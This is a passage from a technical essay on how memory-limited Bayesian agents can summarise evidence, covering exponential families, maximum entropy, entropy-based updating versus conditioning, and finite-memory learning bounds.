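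Now take more than D observations and change one of them slightly. The total curve changes too, at a rate that is itself a curve and depends on the value of that observation. But if D numbers smoothly determine the total, it can move in at most D independent directions, whichever observations the agent changes. All the possible rates of change must therefore be combinations of the same D curves, $w_1(\theta), \dots, w_D(\theta)$. Adding up the small changes from some starting value to x gives

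$$c_x(\theta) = c_{\text{start}}(\theta) + f_1(x)\,w_1(\theta) + \cdots + f_D(x)\,w_D(\theta)$$

Taking exponentials of both sides gives the exponential family.

The conditions matter because the result can fail without them. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that if every value between 0 and θ is equally likely, the largest observation is sufficient, even though these distributions are not an exponential family. This exception arises because the set of possible observations changes with θ. Another commenter asked why an agent could not encode any number of readings as a single real number, such as by interleaving their digits. Wentworth answered that the smoothness condition rules this out. The encoding would not save a real agent any memory anyway, because the combined number needs as many digits as the readings did.

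### What the theorem means for limited memory

Student distributions resemble Gaussians but make extreme values more probable, which makes them useful for modeling data from a sensor that occasionally fails. They do not form an exponential family, and Gayen and Kumar report that estimating the mean and scale of the Student distribution they consider requires the entire sample.

The readings 0, 3, 3 and the readings 1, 1, 4 have the same count, sum (6) and sum of squares (18), so they are interchangeable for a Gaussian model. They are not interchangeable for the Student distribution that Gayen and Kumar use, in which a reading's density is proportional to $[1 + (x-\mu)^2/3]^{-2}$ when the scale is 1. Under that distribution, the first set is 3.3 times as likely with a centre of 3 as with a centre of 1, and the ratio is reversed for the second set. An agent that has kept only the three totals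 cannot tell which of the two centres its readings support.

Gayen and Kumar show that the sum and the sum of squares are sufficient for this Student distribution if the estimator maximises a different function in place of the likelihood. This is useful for quick estimates, but it does not give a Bayesian agent the right posterior, because Bayes' rule uses the ordinary likelihood.

By the theorem, an agent whose observations are independent real numbers must use models that are exponential families, let its memory grow, or accept some loss. Using only exponential families rules out many models with hidden variables. For example, if each reading comes from one of two Gaussians with unknown means, and the agent isn't told which, no fixed set of totals is sufficient. But if the agent is comparing K fully specified models, it only needs to store K − 1 odds, whatever form the models have, as with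 the box of coins.

Real sensors also have limited precision, which makes the result less restrictive in simple cases. If a thermometer has 256 possible readings, the agent needs to store at most 256 counts for any model of independent draws, including a rounded Student distribution. But a camera with a million pixels, each with 256 possible values, has $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible images. It will hardly ever record the same image twice, so a list of counts is no smaller than a list of the images.

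### Beyond independent, identical draws

Observations are often neither independent nor alike, and Wentworth extends the theorem to cover such cases. The simplest extension keeps independence but lets each observation have its own distribution, as when scientists estimate the same physical constants from many different experiments. If D numbers are sufficient, then all but at most D of the observations must have the exponential form:

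$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid\theta) = \prod_{i\in E}p_i(x_i\mid\theta)\;\times\;Z(\theta)\exp\Big(w(\theta)\cdot\sum_{i\notin E}g_i(x_i)\Big)\prod_{i\notin E}h_i(x_i)$$

E is the set of exceptions, which an agent can store unchanged. This takes up to D numbers in addition to the D sums, so the form guarantees only a summary of size 2D. When the observations are also identically distributed, there can be no exceptions, because the observations are interchangeable.

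Wentworth's most general version allows observations to influence one another directly, provided that each influences only a few others. The exceptions are then at most D variables, the variables that directly interact with them, and some of those variables' neighbours. In a circuit of simple logic gates with two inputs and two outputs each, Wentworth puts the number of exceptions below 36D. With D = 10 and a million variables, that is less than 0.04% of the variables. If one variable directly interacts with most of the others, however, the exceptions may include nearly every variable, which would make the result uninformative.

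Wentworth concludes that exponential families should appear in most places where small summaries exist, and that approximate summaries should imply an approximately exponential form, because each step of the proof is smooth. The approximate version is plausible, but the post gives no proof of it and no estimate of how large the errors might be. The generalisation is mostly discouraging for a bounded agent, because it shows that dependence between observations does not by itself offer an easy way around the original theorem.

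### Does the theorem assume too much?

The online post *KPD is a weak obstruction*, whose title abbreviates the theorem's name, argues that an agent can avoid the restriction. It starts from the physicist Edwin Jaynes's definition of sufficiency, which concerns the posterior for a proposition A rather than the sampling of data. A summary T is sufficient for A if P(A | data) = P(A | T(data)). The post assumes only that reordering the observations doesn't change the summary, not that the draws are independent.

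Any such summary can be built from *power sums*: the count of the observations, their sum, the sum of their squares, the sum of their cubes and so on. The author proposes to keep the power sums up to a fixed power m and discard the data. This is supposed to be as convenient as conjugate updating, "apparently without any restrictions on model family".

The difficulty is choosing m. For n observations, the count and the first n power sums determine every value, though not the order. For example, two readings with a sum of 5 and a sum of squares of 13 must be 2 and 3. The full set of power sums therefore holds the same values in another form, and it grows with n. The paper cites a theorem that uses n + 1 dimensions for n points, then explicitly assumes that a few of the sums are enough.

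This further assumption restricts the model. The readings 0, 3, 3 and 1, 1, 4 have the same sum and the same sum of squares, but their sums of cubes are 54 and 66. An agent that stops at m = 2 therefore treats them as equivalent, although they have opposite implications under the Student model. That model does not depend on the order of the readings, so symmetry alone cannot justify the compression.

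The argument in the second half of the post is stronger because it drops the assumption that data points are independent. That half constructs its models with a generalisation of the maximum-entropy method, so the probability of a whole data set depends on the data only through the chosen summary. By the factorisation criterion, that summary is sufficient. Some of these models have power-law tails, which fall off much more slowly than a Gaussian's. According to the author, exponential families do not allow such tails.

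A simpler example is an instrument whose unknown noise level is the same for every reading. If an agent averages over the noise level, the readings are dependent and extreme values are fairly common, yet the three Gaussian totals are still sufficient for the mean. But the agent could instead treat the noise level as a second unknown parameter. Given both parameters, the readings are independent Gaussians and satisfy the theorem.

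This pattern is general for an agent that never stops observing. Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite sequence of observations whose order doesn't affect its probability can be modeled as independent draws given a hidden parameter. The agent has to learn that parameter to forecast the sequence well, and the original sufficiency theorem applies if its conditions on smoothness and possible values hold. The post is right that sufficiency does not require independence, but dropping that requirement helps a long-running agent much less than the post's title suggests.

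A commenter also argued that people can often guess where observations are independent or where a small summary exists, but have no similar way to tell where the post's new distributions should apply. The author replied that power laws and weaker symmetries are common in nature. That is a reason to want such models, but it does not help an agent choose one.

### A store for one proposition

In *The Ap distribution and rule of succession*, Jaynes (2003) imagines a reasoning robot that must search its entire memory whenever it meets a new problem, and so becomes slower with age. Humans seem to remember conclusions and forget the details that led to them. Jaynes proposes a definite mechanism for the robot to do the same.

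For a proposition A, he introduces a set of further propositions $A_p$, one for each number p between 0 and 1. $A_p$ means that the probability of A is p regardless of any other evidence. The robot stores a probability density over p, which takes the place of everything it has learned about A:

$$P(A\mid A_p, E) = p, \qquad P(A\mid E) = \int_0^1 p\;P(A_p\mid E)\,dp$$

The probability of A is only the average of this density. The density's shape determines how far new evidence will move that average. Suppose one agent has examined a penny closely and is almost sure it is fair, while another knows nothing about a strange coin. The first agent's density is proportional to $p^{499}(1-p)^{499}$, and the second's is uniform. Both agents give heads a probability of 1/2. After three heads, the first gives heads a probability of 503/1003, or about 0.501, and the second gives it 4/5. An agent that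 had stored only the number 1/2 could not know which update to make.

Critics object that this is ordinary hierarchical modelling with unusual notation, since in the standard textbook method p is an unknown parameter with a prior, and the calculations are the same. Jaynes's defenders reply that he applies the idea to any proposition and uses the density as a compressed memory, whereas textbooks usually introduce it for repeated trials such as coin tosses.

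The critics are right about the mathematics, and the extension to other propositions is less useful than it sounds. To update the density, the robot needs the probability of the new evidence under each $A_p$. For another toss of the same coin, this is p or 1 − p. But if A is "there was once life on Mars" and the evidence is an unusual mineral, p does not determine how probable the mineral was, so the robot needs a model of Mars. Keeping separate densities for two propositions also loses any connection between them. If two coins came from the same faulty machine, tosses of one are evidence about the other, but the separate densities do not record this connection.

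### Keeping a diary

The summaries so far preserve what an agent needs to keep learning, but an agent may also need to undo something it has learned. The philosopher Brian Skyrms notes in *Three Ways to Give a Probability Assignment a Memory* that an agent cannot do this after updating on a statement S. The update sets the probability of every possibility in which S is false to zero, which erases how probable those possibilities were relative to each other.

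One remedy, which Skyrms credits to Bill Tait, is to store each proposition's old probability alongside the new one at every update. This preserves a perfect memory, but the agent must store more with each thing it learns. Another is to leave a tiny probability on the possibility that S is false, and divide it in the old proportions. This needs no extra machinery, but the agent may confuse these leftover probabilities with genuinely small ones, and after a few updates the information is lost. Infinitesimal numbers, which are smaller than every ordinary positive number, would fix both problems in theory, but Skyrms admits that they would make the method impractical.

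Skyrms's third method is to keep a diary. The agent stores its original prior and a list of all its evidence, and calculates probabilities only when it needs them. To correct a mistake, it deletes the entry. The list keeps growing, but where a sufficient statistic of fixed size exists, the agent can store just the prior's parameters and the current totals instead. Skyrms thought that exponential families, which have such statistics, covered or approximated a considerable range of cases.

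An agent that stores its prior separately from the totals can revise either one later. The agent with the thermometer could replace its initial expectation of 20 degrees with one of 25, at the same weight, and its estimate after the first three readings would change from 22.25 to 23.5. It could also retract a reading. If it learns that the 24 came from a faulty sensor, it subtracts 1 from the count, 24 from the sum and 576 from the sum of squares, and the original prior then gives an estimate of about 21.7. This works only if the agent knows the value of the faulty reading. If it learns instead that the second reading was wrong, it cannot work out what to subtract from the totals 3, 69 and 1,589 alone, because they do not preserve the order of the readings.

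## What does the maximum-entropy principle contribute?

If an agent deletes its readings and keeps only a fixed set of totals, the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem more or less limits it to exponential families. The maximum-entropy principle, which Jaynes introduced in 1957, works in the opposite direction, starting from a few averages the agent knows and selecting one complete probabilistic model that agrees with them.

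The *entropy* of a distribution p is the average log loss of a forecaster who uses p when p is true:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and greatest when all outcomes are equally probable. The maximum-entropy principle is to use the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit the evidence. According to *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* (Williamson, 2024), Jaynes's reason was that this distribution is the least committal about what the evidence leaves open.

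### Jaynes's die

The standard example comes from lectures that Jaynes gave in 1962. *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables*, a course page from Predictive Science Lab, describes someone who has tossed a die N times and reports only that the average number of spots was 4.5, not the 3.5 expected from a fair die. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next toss.

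Many distributions have a mean of 4.5. The die might show only fours and fives, half the time each, or only threes and sixes. To find the distribution with the greatest entropy, multiply each constraint by an adjustable number, called a Lagrange multiplier, and add the results to the entropy:

$$L = -\sum_x p_x \ln p_x + \lambda\Big(\sum_x x\,p_x - 4.5\Big) - \mu\Big(\sum_x p_x - 1\Big)$$

At the maximum, a tiny change in any $p_x$ leaves L unchanged, so the derivative of L with respect to each $p_x$ is zero:

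$$-\ln p_x - 1 + \lambda x - \mu = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_x = \frac{e^{\lambda x}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x=1}^{6} e^{\lambda x}$$

The normalising constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A numerical search gives λ of about 0.371 for a mean of 4.5, so each face is 1.45 times as probable as the face with one spot fewer. In *Maximum entropy principle*, Leclercq sets up the same calculation for a mean of 4.

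| Mean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.103 | 0.123 | 0.146 | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.247 |
| 4.5 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

In this sense the principle generates a model. The agent supplies one number and gets a probability for every possible observation. It can then calculate other probabilities that were not in the report, such as the probability of an even number, which is 0.59. Successive tosses are independent in the model unless a constraint links them.

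The derivation is the same for any list of averages. If the agent knows the average values of $f_1(x), \dots, f_k(x)$, the result is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\big[\lambda_1 f_1(x) + \cdots + \lambda_k f_k(x)\big]$$

which is an exponential family. Constraining the mean and the mean square of a real-valued reading gives the Gaussian. The agent needs to store only the k averages, plus a count so that it can keep them up to date.

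But an average from a small sample can be badly misleading. If the agent has seen only one toss, a six, then the only distribution with a mean of 6 gives a six a probability of 1. A more careful agent would take the exponential form from the principle but put a prior on λ and update it by Bayes' rule. It would still need to store only the number of tosses and the sum of the spots.

### The guarantee against the worst case

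Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give a more precise reason to use the maximum-entropy distribution than that it is "least committal". They trace this reason back at least to Topsøe's work in 1979. In a game, a forecaster announces a distribution, then an opponent called Nature chooses any distribution that satisfies the constraints and draws the outcome from it. The maximum-entropy distribution is the forecast that minimizes the worst-case expected log loss.

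The proof takes two steps. The log loss of the maximum-entropy forecast on outcome x is $\log Z - \lambda x$, so its expected value depends only on the mean of x. The constraint fixes that mean at 4.5, so the expected loss is 2.33 bits under every distribution that satisfies it. If threes and sixes each occur half the time, for example, the forecaster loses 3.13 bits on each three and 1.53 bits on each six, which average 2.33. If fours and fives each occur half the time, the losses are 2.60 and 2.06 bits, which also average 2.33.

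If the forecaster announces any other distribution, Nature can respond with the maximum-entropy one. The forecaster then loses more on average than the entropy of Nature's distribution, which here is 2.33 bits, so every other forecast has a worse worst case. For example, a forecaster who gives fours and fives probability 0.3 each and the other faces 0.1 each loses only 1.74 bits if Nature uses only fours and fives, but 3.32 bits if it uses only threes and sixes.

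This guarantee matters for the demand for accuracy, which is also measured by log loss. It holds only if the true distribution satisfies the constraints. If the die is fair, the forecast built for a mean of 4.5 loses 2.86 bits per toss, while a forecaster who knew nothing and gave every face 1/6 would lose 2.58. Even when the constraints hold, the cautious forecast can lose more than a better-informed one. Someone who knew that the die showed only fours and fives would lose one bit per toss. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether people should use the principle, and they note that worst-case reasoning has its own problems.

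### Where do the constraints come from?

In the earlier example, a coin alternates between heads and tails for twenty tosses. If the agent records only the number of heads, which is ten, the maximum-entropy distribution over sequences of twenty tosses gives all $2^{20}$ sequences the same probability, as if the coin were fair. If the agent instead records how often the outcome changed, which is 19 times out of 19, the distribution puts all the probability on the two alternating sequences. The data are the same in both cases, and the maximum-entropy principle doesn't determine which of the two quantities is worth recording.

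A failed forecast may reveal that a constraint is missing. Jaynes gives the example of sugar dissolved in water in *Clearing Up Mysteries*, a talk published in 1989. Water molecules hit each sugar molecule equally from all sides, so a calculation from this fact alone predicts no net drift, yet the sugar spreads out. The calculation had left out the information that the sugar was more concentrated in some places than in others. Once Jaynes included it, he obtained Einstein's formula for the rate of diffusion. He said that rejecting a calculation because its prediction fails is like disconnecting a fire alarm because the bell keeps ringing. But a failed prediction does not identify the missing information, and Jaynes already knew what to add.

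### Feature induction

*Inducing Features of Random Fields* (Della Pietra, Della Pietra and Lafferty, 1995) describes how to automate the search for constraints. Its main application is a program that builds a model of English spelling from a collection of words. A *feature* is a property that a string of characters may have, such as a lowercase letter in a certain position, and the model is exponential in its features. The program starts with a model in which all strings of a given length are equally probable, then repeats four steps.

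1. **Propose.** The designer supplies simple features that each concern one position. The candidates are these simple features and every combination of a simple feature with a neighbouring one that is already in the model.
2. **Measure the gain.** For each candidate, the program compares its frequency $\tilde p$ in the data with its probability q under the current model. If the candidate is either present or absent, the gain is
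$$\tilde p\,\log\frac{\tilde p}{q} + (1-\tilde p)\,\log\frac{1-\tilde p}{1-q}$$
3. **Add the best.** The candidate with the largest gain joins the model.
4. **Refit.** The program adjusts all the weights until the model's average for every feature matches the average in the data.

The gain of a candidate feature is how much the log-likelihood per example would rise if the feature received its best weight and all other weights stayed the same. For example, if a feature occurs in 45% of the examples and the model gives it a probability of 25%, the gain is 0.14 bits per example. Refitting the other weights can only improve the fit further, so the full improvement on the training data is at least as large as the gain. Computing the gain takes little enough computation that a program can score thousands of candidates at a time.

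Refitting solves a maximum-entropy problem. Della Pietra and colleagues prove that the weights that maximize likelihood are the ones that make the averages match, and that the resulting distribution is the closest to the starting model among all distributions with matching averages. Each new feature therefore adds one constraint.

In the spelling model, the program first picked the feature "lowercase letter", with a weight of 1.944. Replacing a character that isn't a lowercase letter with one that is therefore makes a string about seven times as probable. With this feature alone, the model still produced gibberish such as "ijjiir" and "zcngotcnx". The program next picked two adjacent lowercase letters. The first thousand features included "ing" and "ly" at the end of a word, and a lowercase letter followed by a capital, which the model strongly penalized. Random strings from the model then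 included "was", "homes" and "there", along with strings that resemble English words, such as "reloverated" and "anditing".

This is some progress toward novelty, since the designer did not give the program "ing". But the program could only combine features it was given, and because it adds them one at a time, it can miss a pattern. For example, suppose the data are pairs of successive tosses of the alternating coin. Every initial candidate concerns a single toss, and heads occurs half the time both in the data and in the uniform model, so each candidate's gain is zero. "Heads, then tails" has a gain of 0.21 bits, but it becomes a candidate only after one of its parts has joined the model, so a program that stops when no candidate has a positive gain would never find it.

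Adding too many features is also a risk. Della Pietra and colleagues note that a model with one feature for each training example can fit the data almost perfectly and be useless on anything new. The gain on the training data is never negative, so it does not indicate when to stop. Worthless features can also produce a gain by chance. Among a thousand independent worthless candidates, the best will typically raise the likelihood of a large data set by a factor of a few hundred.

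The method takes a lot of computation for a bounded agent, partly because the normalising constant Z is a sum over all possible observations. There are about $6 \times 10^{19}$ strings of ten printable characters, too many to add up, so the program estimates the averages it needs by Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws one character at random given the others. One batch of random strings is enough to score all the candidates, but the program needs new samples after every refit because the model has changed.

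Finding the right features also requires access to the data, which may take a lot of memory even though the maximum-entropy model itself needs little. To measure a candidate's gain, the program must know how often the candidate occurred in the examples. An agent that has kept only the averages for its current features cannot look this up. It can store the examples, keep running averages for every candidate in case one proves useful, or start counting now and wait for more examples. With 1,000 features in the model and 100 simple ones to combine with them, tracking every candidate could mean maintaining up to 100,000 averages.

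### Does entropy updating agree with Bayes' rule?

Many advocates also use entropy to revise a model that the agent already has. Of all the distributions that satisfy a new constraint, the agent adopts the one with the smallest KL divergence from its old distribution:

$$D(P\,\|\,P_{\text{old}}) = \sum P\log\frac{P}{P_{\text{old}}}$$

If the old distribution is uniform, this is the same as maximising entropy. Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, argue that Bayes' rule is a special case of this method, a result they credit to P. M. Williams. They apply it to the joint distribution of the hypothesis θ and the observation x, for which the divergence splits into two parts:

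$$D\big(P(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{old}}(x)\big) + \sum_x P(x)\,D\big(P(\theta\mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{old}}(\theta\mid x)\big)$$

When the agent observes the outcome, all the probability of x moves to it, which fixes the left-hand part. Nothing constrains the right-hand part, which is smallest when the conditional probabilities don't change. The new probability of θ is therefore $P_{\text{old}}(\theta\mid x)$, as in Bayes' rule. For the box of coins, one head raises the probability of "weighted" to 0.62, as before. If the agent only glimpsed the coin and is 90% sure that it landed heads, the same argument yields Jeffrey's rule, and the probability of "weighted" becomes 0.9 × 0.615 + 0.1 × 0.286, or 0.58.

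*Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) extends the method to an agent that knows only the expected value of some function of x. Such a constraint does not fix the whole distribution of x, so the two approaches can give different results.

The best-known example is Bas van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem, as told in Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* (2014), a different paper with the same title. Judy is lost in a region that is half Red territory and half Blue. Each half contains a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and she thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four. Just before her radio gives out, her headquarters tells her that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area.

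Entropy updating raises the probability of Blue from 0.5 to 0.533, even though the message does not seem to bear on whether Judy is in Red or Blue territory. If r is the new probability of Red, shifting the odds within Red from even to 3 to 1 adds 0.189r bits to the divergence, because the shift affects only the part of the distribution that lies in Red. Lowering r slightly below 0.5 therefore reduces the total. Grünwald and Halpern point out that any odds other than even raise the probability of Blue, so Judy would also have moved toward Blue if the message had said 1 to 3.

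Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony had already found a general form of this difficulty in 1971. Jaynes's die illustrates it. An agent that knows nothing gives "three or four" a probability of 1/3. In the table, this probability falls to 0.32 if the agent learns that the mean is 4, and to 0.28 if the mean is 4.5. Means below 3.5 lower it in the same way. But by the ordinary rules of probability, the agent's present probability must equal the average of its probabilities after each possible report of the mean, weighted by how probable the reports are. If every report except 3.5 lowers the probability, the average can be 1/3 only if the agent is already certain that the report will be 3.5.

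Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, restates the conclusion for the long-run average of any quantity. An agent with only background knowledge would have to be certain that this average will equal the expected value it now calculates. Friedman and Shimony found that unacceptable because it turns ignorance into certainty. Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, reply that the result shows the principle is consistent with Bayes' equation. This reply does not help much, because an agent that is certain the mean is 3.5 is consistent but has no coherent way to learn that it is 4.5.

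A better reply is that a constraint is not an observation. Caticha and Giffin define information as whatever constrains the acceptable posteriors. On this view, "the expected value is 4.5" restricts what the agent may believe, but it is not an event to which the agent could have assigned a probability in advance, so the averaging argument does not apply. This position is coherent but less convincing for an agent that calculates averages from its own observations, because the average of N recorded tosses is an event.

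Suppose the agent starts by treating all $6^N$ sequences of N recorded tosses as equally probable, then conditions on the average toss being 4.5. The number of sequences with given frequencies grows roughly as $e^{NH}$, where H is the entropy of those frequencies in natural units. For large N, nearly all the sequences with the right average therefore have frequencies close to the maximum-entropy ones in the last row of the table. The probability that a randomly chosen recorded toss was a six is then about 0.35, which agrees with the principle. But the probability of a six on the *next* toss is still 1/6, because the agent started out treating the tosses as independent and fair. To forecast the next toss from the record, it needs a prior under which the die's bias is unknown, and the forecast then depends partly on that prior.

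### What the messenger might have said

Grünwald and Halpern attribute the problem to the set of possibilities on which the agent updates. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat. A "naive" space contains only the three possible locations of the car, and conditioning on "not door 3" gives doors 1 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each. A "sophisticated" space also includes what the host would do in each case. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open door 2 or door 3, and we assume he picks at random. He is therefore twice as likely to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2 as if it is behind door 1, so door 2 gets a probability of 2/3.

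The naive calculation is safe exactly when the probability of receiving the message is the same in every situation the message leaves open, a condition called *coarsening at random*. No strategy for the host satisfies it for both doors. For example, if he always opens door 3 when he can, the naive answer is right when he opens door 3. But he then opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, so the naive answer is wrong in that case.

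Jeffrey's rule needs a similar but stricter condition, which holds in some realistic cases. The longer version of Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* examines about the simplest constraint that Jeffrey's rule cannot handle, in which the agent learns the probabilities of two overlapping events. By contrast with Jeffrey's rule, entropy updating under this constraint agrees with conditioning in a sophisticated space only in essentially trivial cases. The paper also reports a proof by Teddy Seidenfeld, building on Friedman and Shimony, that no sophisticated space exists in which conditioning gives the entropy answer to Judy's problem.

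*Probability Update* (Grove and Halpern, 2013) argues that plain conditioning solves Judy's problem and agrees with intuition. Suppose, for illustration, that headquarters would send the 3-to-1 message with probability 0.3 if Judy were in the Red Headquarters Company area, 0.1 if she were in the Red Second Company area, and 0.2 if she were anywhere in Blue. Bayes' rule then gives probabilities of 0.375 and 0.125 for the two Red areas and 0.25 for each Blue area. The odds within Red are 3 to 1, and the total probability of Blue stays at one half. If the message were more probable in Blue, the probability of Blue would rise, as it should.

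However, Judy would need these numbers. Grünwald and Halpern concede that she would almost certainly have had no sophisticated space in mind before the call, and could not have known what form it should take until she heard the reply. The size of the space is also a problem. In another of their examples, a computer tracks which of 100 people have a disease, which gives $2^{100}$ possibilities even without including what the computer might be told and why. A bounded agent therefore has good reason to work in a small space, but both conditioning and entropy updating can mislead it there.

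An agent that records averages from its own sensors can avoid most of this. If it decides in advance which averages to keep, it knows what it would have recorded in every case. It can then use the maximum-entropy principle to choose the form of the model and Bayes' rule to learn the weights. In feature induction, however, the program chooses its averages after examining the data, and it chooses the most surprising ones. That selection is informative, like the host's choice of door, and an agent that ignores it will trust its new features too much.

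### Other entropies

The exponential form comes from the logarithm in the definition of entropy, so a different definition leads to different models. For any loss function, Grünwald and Dawid define the entropy of a distribution p as the smallest expected loss that a decision maker can achieve when p is true. For log loss, this is the usual entropy. Under broad conditions, maximising this entropy is again the main step in finding the decision with the smallest worst-case expected loss, and constraints on averages yield what they call a generalised exponential family.

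Some of these families have heavy tails. Suppose the agent fixes a mean of 0 and a variance of 3 but maximises $\int \sqrt{p(x)}\,dx$, which is equivalent to the Tsallis entropy with parameter 1/2. The Lagrange condition makes $1/\sqrt{p(x)}$ equal to a constant plus a multiple of $x^2$, so

$$p(x) \propto \Big(1 + \frac{x^2}{3}\Big)^{-2}$$

This is the Student distribution that suits a sensor with occasional failures. The usual entropy with the same constraints gives a Gaussian, which loses about 0.28 bits more per reading than the Student distribution does if the Student distribution is true. The two averages are enough to specify the Student model but not to do Bayesian learning within it, as in the earlier example of the readings 0, 3, 3 and 1, 1, 4.

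Caticha and Giffin reject these alternatives as tools for updating. They require that when an agent knows two systems to be independent, it must reach the same conclusions whether it analyses them separately or together. A family of entropies with one free parameter meets this requirement, so earlier critics concluded that the requirement does not single out the logarithmic entropy. Caticha and Giffin reply that the parameter must have the same value for all systems, since any two systems might be independent of a third. They then choose the value that gives the logarithmic entropy, because that entropy has been successful in physics for systems in or near thermal equilibrium.

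The appeal to physics persuades only someone who already wants a single entropy for every problem. An agent choosing a family of models for a particular sensor doesn't need a single entropy, and Caticha and Giffin accept that other entropies may be useful for purposes other than inference. The agent needs some reason to expect heavy tails, and a mean and a variance can't provide one because a Gaussian can match both.

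## How much is lost when memory is too small?

Even a simple count eventually outgrows a fixed memory, and so do the odds between "fair" and "weighted" for the box of coins. The agent has to round them, and over a long run the rounding causes lasting errors. Since about 1970, theorists have worked out the minimum loss of accuracy for an agent whose memory is too small.

### Telling two coins apart

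Hellman and Cover (1970) solved the simplest case exactly in *Learning with Finite Memory*. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and the agent has to work out which. The agent's memory has m possible states, and a fixed rule, which may use random numbers, updates the state after each toss. The agent can watch any number of tosses.

Let γ be the largest likelihood ratio that a single observation can supply, divided by the smallest. Here heads gives 0.6/0.4 and tails gives 0.4/0.6, so γ is 2.25. If the hypotheses have prior probabilities $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$, the least achievable long-run probability of error is

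$$P^* = \frac{2\sqrt{\pi_0\pi_1\gamma^{m-1}} - 1}{\gamma^{m-1} - 1}, \qquad\text{which for equal priors is}\qquad P^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{(m-1)/2} + 1}$$

The formula assumes that m is large enough for the evidence to outweigh the prior. For the 60/40 coin with equal priors, the error is $1/(1.5^{m-1} + 1)$. The earlier box has a γ of 4 because its two coins are easier to tell apart.

| Memory states | Bits | Least error, 60% or 40% heads | Least error, "fair" or "weighted" |
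|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.229 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |

With two states, an agent facing the 60/40 coin can do no better than remember the last toss and guess accordingly, so it is wrong 40% of the time. With ten states, the obvious design is a counter that moves up one step for heads and down one for tails, and stays put if a toss would take it past either end. This counter is wrong 11.6% of the time. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, a survey by Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), explains how Hellman and Cover improved on it. In their design, a contrary toss moves the agent out of an end state only with some small probability. The agent then spends nearly all its time at the two ends, and it is at the right end $1.5^9$, or about 38, times as often as at the wrong one. If it leaves on 1% of contrary tosses,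 it is wrong 2.8% of the time. Smaller probabilities bring the error closer to 2.5%, but the agent then takes longer to recover from a wrong guess.

More tosses do not remove this error. For an agent with a full record, evidence accumulates without limit. After 100 tosses of the 60% coin, a typical record has 20 more heads than tails, which gives odds of about 3,300 to 1. To show that a finite memory cannot do this, Hellman and Cover compared how often the agent occupies each state, in the long run, under the two hypotheses. If the states are in order of this ratio, it grows by a factor of at most γ from one state to the next, and so by at most $\gamma^{m-1}$ over the whole memory. The error rates α and β under the two hypotheses must therefore satisfy

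$$\frac{\alpha\beta}{(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)} \ge \gamma^{-(m-1)}$$

and setting α equal to β gives the formula for equal priors. In the ten-state machine, the top state is evidence of about 38 to 1 whether the agent has watched a thousand tosses or a trillion. Locking in an answer would not help, because an unlucky run early on would then make a mistake permanent.

An agent that forecasts with the ten-state machine, weighting the two coins by how reliable its state is, loses about 0.003 bits per toss more than someone who knows the coin, or about 2,900 bits over a million tosses. If the agent kept exact odds instead, its total extra loss would be at most one bit, by the loss bound for mixtures.

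The result depends on the rule never changing. Berg and colleagues describe a scheme that Thomas Cover published in 1969, in which four states and a clock are enough to drive the error to zero. The agent alternately tests for an unbroken run of heads and an unbroken run of tails, gradually lengthening the runs, and changes its guess whenever a test succeeds. If the i-th test requires a run of $\log_2 i$ tosses, the 60% coin passes the i-th test for heads with probability of about $i^{-0.74}$, and the i-th test for tails with probability of about $i^{-1.32}$. The probabilities for heads have an infinite sum and those for tails a finite one, so the agent keeps completing runs of heads but eventually completes its last run of tails. An agent with a fixed memory still can't drive its error to zero this way, because the clock needs about $\log_2 n$ bits to count n tosses.

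Randomness can also save memory. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) showed that for any number of states m, there are problems on which a two-state rule that uses random numbers is almost always right, while every m-state rule without them does barely better than guessing. But *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) proved that for any one problem, a rule without random numbers can do as well if it has a fixed number of extra bits of memory. An agent with a large memory therefore gains little from randomness here.

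### A posterior that does not compress

Four bits are plenty for the two-coin problem, but some problems need far more memory than it takes to store their answers. Suppose a wall has n switches, and an unknown subset of them is connected to a lamp. The lamp is lit when an odd number of the connected switches are on. Every minute someone sets all the switches at random, and the agent sees the settings and whether the lamp is lit. The agent's task, known as *parity learning*, is to find the connected switches.

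With enough memory, this is easy. Each observation is an equation in the n unknowns, and a few more than n random equations are usually enough to solve for all of them by Gaussian elimination, which eliminates one unknown at a time. Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that the number of observations needed grows exponentially with n if the learner has less than $n^2/25$ bits of memory. For 1,000 switches, the threshold is 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes. A learner with little more than n bits can still succeed, but slowly, by testing the $2^n$ possible subsets in turn.

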